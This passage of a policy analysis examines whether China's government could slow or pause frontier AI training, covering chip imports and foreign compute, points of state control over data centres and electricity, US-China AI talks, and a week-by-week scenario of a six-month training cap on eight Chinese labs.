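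Officials could also offer a substitute. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own, so some buyers stood to gain from a switch to domestic chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The discounts helped to make up for the extra power these chips need to do the same work.

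The developers also had their own reasons to buy Chinese chips. Washington had banned the H20 at short notice in 2025 and could do the same to any other chip. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would move part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips, according to 정. The report came just over two weeks after the new American rule, so the shift may have been a response to Washington more than to 16 months of pressure from Beijing.

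### Training abroad and smuggling

Chinese developers could also comply at home while using Nvidia chips abroad. They have been renting advanced processors in foreign data centres to develop their models. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thought the training might have happened abroad. The article doesn't describe the signs, so its claim still needs to be confirmed.

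On 16 November 2026 the American government started requiring a licence to export AI chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Direct sales to China would have come to less than $10 billion a year if they had continued at $2.4 billion a quarter. On these rough figures, Chinese companies may have been getting several times as much Nvidia computing power through foreign data centres as through legal imports.

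Some foreign providers seem to have depended heavily on these customers. Earlier that month, Nvidia reportedly told the providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

Smuggling is harder to measure. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Most of that activity came before Beijing began discouraging purchases, so it shows that Chinese buyers were willing to get round American law, not that they were defying their own government. The later evidence is thinner. AsiaOne's sources said that small numbers of H200s had entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. One of them said that sellers there were asking more than 20 million yuan for a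 server with Blackwell chips. The asking price doesn't show that any were sold, and nobody has linked these servers to a particular developer.

Beijing doesn't seem to have minded Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Officials were content to leave most of the licensed H200s outside the mainland, where these companies could still use them. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry publicly promised countermeasures when Washington moved to restrict remote access. If Beijing had wanted its companies to train fewer models, it would have had less reason to object.

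### A change of supplier

Beijing wanted developers to depend less on American technology but still build better models. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing is willing to go without Nvidia's better chips so that Chinese chipmakers get more customers. The exceptions fit both aims. Officials offered the limited supply of H200s for training, which a slowdown would restrict first, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

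Chinese suppliers couldn't meet the demand that officials were directing to them. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company was limiting foreign sales because it struggled to supply enough AI chips at home. The guidance may therefore have slowed some developers, but only as a side effect, and officials responded to the shortage by letting more Nvidia chips in.

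This makes the case a weak precedent for a slowdown. Developers gave up Nvidia chips when they had Chinese chips, subsidies and foreign data centres to fall back on, and they asked for exemptions when those weren't enough. A lab that agreed to train less would have no such fallback unless its rivals slowed down too.

The licensing process could be more useful to a government that did want a slowdown. To get H200s, a company has to tell officials how many it wants and what for, so officials learn something about its training plans before the chips arrive and could refuse the largest requests. But they would learn nothing this way about chips made in China, which don't pass through customs.

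## Could signalling slow or pause the training of frontier models?

Customs officers can count Nvidia chips at a port, but officials know much less about what developers do with them in data centres. Unlike a model release, a training run is invisible to outsiders and may never lead to a product. Chatbot registration comes too late to help officials monitor training, since companies apply only when they have a finished model.

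### What officials could see and switch off

Seven things could tell officials about training or let them interfere with it.

| Point of control | What officials can observe | How fast they could act | How a developer could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Import declarations, buyers' stated plans, Chinese chipmakers' sales | Days for new deliveries, but no effect on installed chips | Use existing stock, or rent chips abroad |
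| Large data centres | Location, owner, size, usually the main tenants | Days, through the operator | Spread work over smaller sites, or describe training as customer service |
| Electricity | Each large site's consumption | Hours | Hide training among other computing at the same site |
| State cloud capacity | Which customers rent which chips | Hours or days | Rent from a private cloud or build a data centre |
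| Funding and listings | Share sales and large investors | Days for a listing, months before cash runs out | Spend money already raised, or a parent company's profits |
| Staff travel | Passports and departures | Immediately | None needed, since staff can train models at home |
| Data | Government datasets, documents filed at registration | Weeks | Use existing copies, public web pages or text that models generate |

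Officials could stop a training run directly only through the data centre, its electricity or a state cloud. A developer that can't buy more chips, sell shares or send staff abroad can keep training with what it has, so these restrictions would work only as threats, and slowly against a company with plenty of money. A November headline in the news outlet Yicai said that 31 investors had surfaced in a large DeepSeek fundraising and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control. Officials could press investors one by one, but a lab that already had their money could ignore them for some time.

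Chips look like the best place to start because few companies make them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Huawei presumably knows who bought most of them, so officials could get a list of the largest owners from one company. But stopping sales would do little to slow a training run already under way.

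### How many places could train a frontier model?

Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate how much power the computers at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could use. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and worked out how much heat the units could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for powerful AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of the four appeared to be running.

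They used Huawei's sales figures to guess which chips were inside the Horinger campus, and estimated that its computing power equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that researchers use as a yardstick. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, one in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and one in Wuhu. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

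These estimates suggest that the whole Horinger site would need roughly six weeks to do 10²⁶ calculations, the reported threshold in the October export draft. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision that developers often use, and the six-week figure assumes that a training run would achieve a third of that speed. Across the range of estimates, the time would be three and a half to 14 weeks.

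Smaller sites would take much longer. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, or about 24 megawatts each on average. That is a twelfth of Horinger's capacity, so an average site filled with similar chips would need over a year for the same run. Developers can combine several sites, but chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections between cities leave them idle much of the time.

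So officials trying to stop only the very largest runs would have a short list of places to watch, unlike the inspectors who had to hunt for hidden bitcoin mines. The list would grow, though. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). On Huawei's published specifications, each chip should have about half the computing power of an H100, which would give the site about as much as Horinger.

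Large training may also happen outside the eight best-known developers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, the food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is true, a request to those eight would miss at least one company with a serious training programme.

### Seeing the building but not the work

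A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Huawei's servers at Horinger can do both. The site probably also has many customers, so cutting its electricity would stop a training run within seconds but would also stop everything else running there.

A data centre's electricity use offers some clues about whether it is training models. Training can make power use jump up and down as thousands of chips calculate together and then wait for one another, while demand from customers rises and falls with the time of day. But operators can smooth out the jumps with batteries, and a site that both trains models and serves customers has a mixed pattern. At the Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, the energy company Envision takes wind power directly and stores some in batteries, according to China Money Network's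 *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), so the public grid may not supply all the electricity the computers use.

The cloud operator knows more, because it assigns the chips. A customer that holds 50,000 chips for six weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world, is almost certainly training something. The state could ask its own telecoms companies, which run large clouds, for such records, but it would also have to ask many private operators. Everlyn and colleagues found more than 60 operators, and some of the biggest have never listed their shares. They say one company leases about a fifth of the country's capacity. Alibaba runs its own cloud, so officials checking on Alibaba would have to rely on the company's own records.

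Beijing would have little chance of checking foreign data centres, where Chinese developers have trained models on better chips. American policy may reduce this problem by accident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that new restrictions had curtailed remote access, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If it becomes harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, they would have to do more of their training in China, where Beijing can find it.

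If Beijing privately asked its developers to stop training, foreign governments would have more trouble than Chinese officials finding out whether the developers had complied. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without something like the identity checks that banks run on customers. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Chinese officials surely know more than that, since data centres need land and grid connections.

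### Would developers believe the request?

Developers have heard many official warnings. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that when Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. The ministries behind the October export draft said it was partly a response to the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). TC260's latest framework calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China also describes a Chinese standard on responding to AI emergencies and a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law.

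A lab could agree with all of this and keep training at full speed, because none of it is a request to stop. The instructions to expand are more specific. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council wants new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China Money Network reports a $560 billion plan for information infrastructure and nearly 90 data centres planned for Ulanqab alone. Local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. An official who wanted fewer chips in use would be working against the goals of many other officials.

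But AI Plus is about using models, and a pause in training needn't reduce their use. China already has more than 700 million AI users, and developers don't have enough chips to serve them all as well as they would like. A request to put customers first and postpone the biggest training runs would help meet the adoption targets, and would be easier to believe than a sudden announcement that frontier models were too dangerous. But developers might then expect the limit to end as soon as more chips arrived.

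A pause is harder to reconcile with the race with America. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. China's best advantage may be energy. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply that could help narrow the gap. Leaders spending heavily to make up for worse chips would need a very good reason to leave those chips underused. Developers would probably look for that reason in evidence of a dangerous model or in a deal with Washington.

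### What the two governments have agreed

The current US-China talks on AI stem from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when both presidents agreed to start a dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

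Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. The White House said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

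On 10 November Bessent said that the United States and China expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment, and that either government could quickly warn the other about a serious incident. A week later the talks were still due, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the talks had taken place.

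The clearest result came from the Shenzhen meeting, where Bessent said both presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing either side has described so far would limit how much computing power a developer uses for training.

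American companies have gone further. On 18 November OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, 刘 reports. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. These delays are short, each company chose its own, and rivals have only the companies' statements as evidence of them.

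On 6 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the American industry shouldn't pause unilaterally. He would support a verifiable global pause that included China. He thought the chances of one were "very low, particularly the chances of keeping it in place for an extended period", but that it was worth trying for (The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026)). He said a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026)).

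He thought a different kind of slowdown was more realistic, in which democracies would restrict themselves and constrain China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party. The measures against China would include export controls on chips and action against companies that train models on the output of stronger American ones, according to iNews24's *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼* (2026), a South Korean report.

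The *Global Times* replied two days later. In Ma's article, the researcher Liu Wei said such arguments turn safety into a tool and apply zero-sum thinking to a shared danger. The newspaper also published a commentary whose headline described Amodei's call as "about self-interest, not safety". But Ma's article quoted an American academic at a university in China who welcomed cooperation on testing models and reporting incidents, so the newspaper wasn't rejecting safety talks altogether.

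The foreign ministry's answer was milder than its September complaint about fear-mongering. Its spokesperson Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and measures to stop AI getting out of control, but neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

Amodei's proposal makes it politically risky for Chinese officials to support a pause. It combines a pause with steps to hold China back, so a request from Beijing to train less could look like giving in to an American company. Developers who wanted to ignore the request would have a patriotic excuse. An agreement in which American labs visibly gave something up would weaken that excuse, but Trump has rejected calls for a pause, saying it would give China an edge.

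### Could Beijing stop its developers quickly?

Amodei's prediction that China may restrain its own developers assumes that its leaders could do so. Angela Zhang's account of China's regulatory cycle suggests they could, because every agency rushes to help once the top leaders have decided. China has few leading developers and few sites where they could train the largest models. The state also has power over the developers' executives, licences and electricity. If the leaders came to see a frontier model as a threat to the Party, they would have a stronger motive to act than they ever had to discipline delivery apps.

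The record suggests that Chinese companies comply when Beijing forces them to, as it did with Ant, the tutoring industry and imports of H200 chips. When officials only asked, food-delivery companies kept their subsidies and carmakers kept their discounts, even though both had fewer ways to hide what they were doing than an AI lab does.

The other side of the debate doesn't claim that Chinese leaders lack power. Amodei mostly doubts that a pause could be kept going. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames bureaucracy for failures of cooperation between the United States and China, arguing that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, support from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The same argument applies within China. The CAC knows how to test a chatbot's political answers, the commerce ministry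 knows about exports and the NDRC wants growth, but no agency has shown that it can tell whether a lab is training a model it promised not to train.

The ban on bitcoin mining lost force as prices rose, but it is a better precedent for smaller training runs than for the largest ones, which are harder to hide. Smaller runs matter because developers also improve models through better methods, extra training after the main run and learning from other models' answers, none of which a cap on the size of training runs would restrict.

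Both sides could therefore be right about different time periods. An order from China's top leaders could probably stop the largest domestic training runs within days. Keeping them stopped for a year would need monitoring that China doesn't seem to have yet, and the first lab to restart would gain more with each month of the pause. A private request would initially lack both the force of an order and the monitoring.

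### A six-month cap, week by week

Suppose that in January 2027 officials privately ask Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax to refrain for 26 weeks from training any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They say that the top leadership supports the request, but they put nothing in writing, send no inspectors and mention no penalty.

Week 1 goes best if officials meet all eight companies together, because each can see that its rivals have heard the same thing. No company is likely to refuse. If officials call them in one at a time, each has to guess what the others heard, and some will quietly carry on training until they find out.

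In week 2 the companies start asking whether the cap covers half-finished runs, extra training after the main run, or training in a data centre in Malaysia. Officials with little technical knowledge may take weeks to answer, and meanwhile each lab will choose the reading that suits it. A lab with a large run under way will probably finish it. Some of the early compliance will be meaningless because it will come from companies that weren't planning runs that large.

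By week 3 or 4 a journalist will probably have heard about the request, as happened with the private instructions on Nvidia chips. The leak could help, since every lab would know that every other lab knew. But foreign reporters will ask the foreign ministry to comment. If a spokesperson denies that there is a cap, or says that China will never slow down, the labs will wonder how serious the request was. Officials would do better to have a public explanation ready, such as the need to serve customers first.

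Labs could easily get through weeks 5 to 8 of a pause. They can clean data, run small experiments and lend their chips to the teams that serve customers. Anthropic has postponed a run for about this long without giving up its plans. The data centres will be as busy as before, so officials will learn almost nothing from their electricity use. A less scrupulous lab could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, stop, and then continue from the same weights under a new name, which would keep each part under the limit even though the total exceeded it.

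The request would most probably start to fail between weeks 9 and 13, when one of the eight, or a company like Meituan that never got the request, releases an unexpectedly good model. Its rivals couldn't tell whether the company trained the model before the cap, within the cap using clever methods, or in breach of it. Officials could settle the question if cloud operators had been sending them records of which customers were using large blocks of chips. If officials had only the company's assurance, the others would have little reason to keep waiting. The big platforms might comply for longer than the start-ups, because officials can hurt their other businesses.

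If the cap survives into weeks 14 to 20, the main pressure on it will come from abroad. Anthropic's postponed run could have produced a new model by then. Chinese labs will tell the NDRC and the industry ministry that they are falling behind, and at least one will ask for an exemption, arguing that its model matters for national security or runs on Chinese chips. The ministries would be very tempted to grant it, but a single exemption would probably end the cap for everyone. An American delay of similar length would do more to keep the labs patient than another meeting in Beijing.

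From week 21 the labs start booking chips for the day the cap ends, and some begin a little early. Officials who want an extension have to say so before then. In week 27 several large runs start at once. A lab that had planned a six-week run for week 4 finishes it in week 33 instead of week 10, a delay of 23 weeks. But the lab has had five extra months to improve its data and methods, so its model will be better than the one it would have trained in January, and the cap will have delayed the lab's progress in capabilities by less than 23 weeks.
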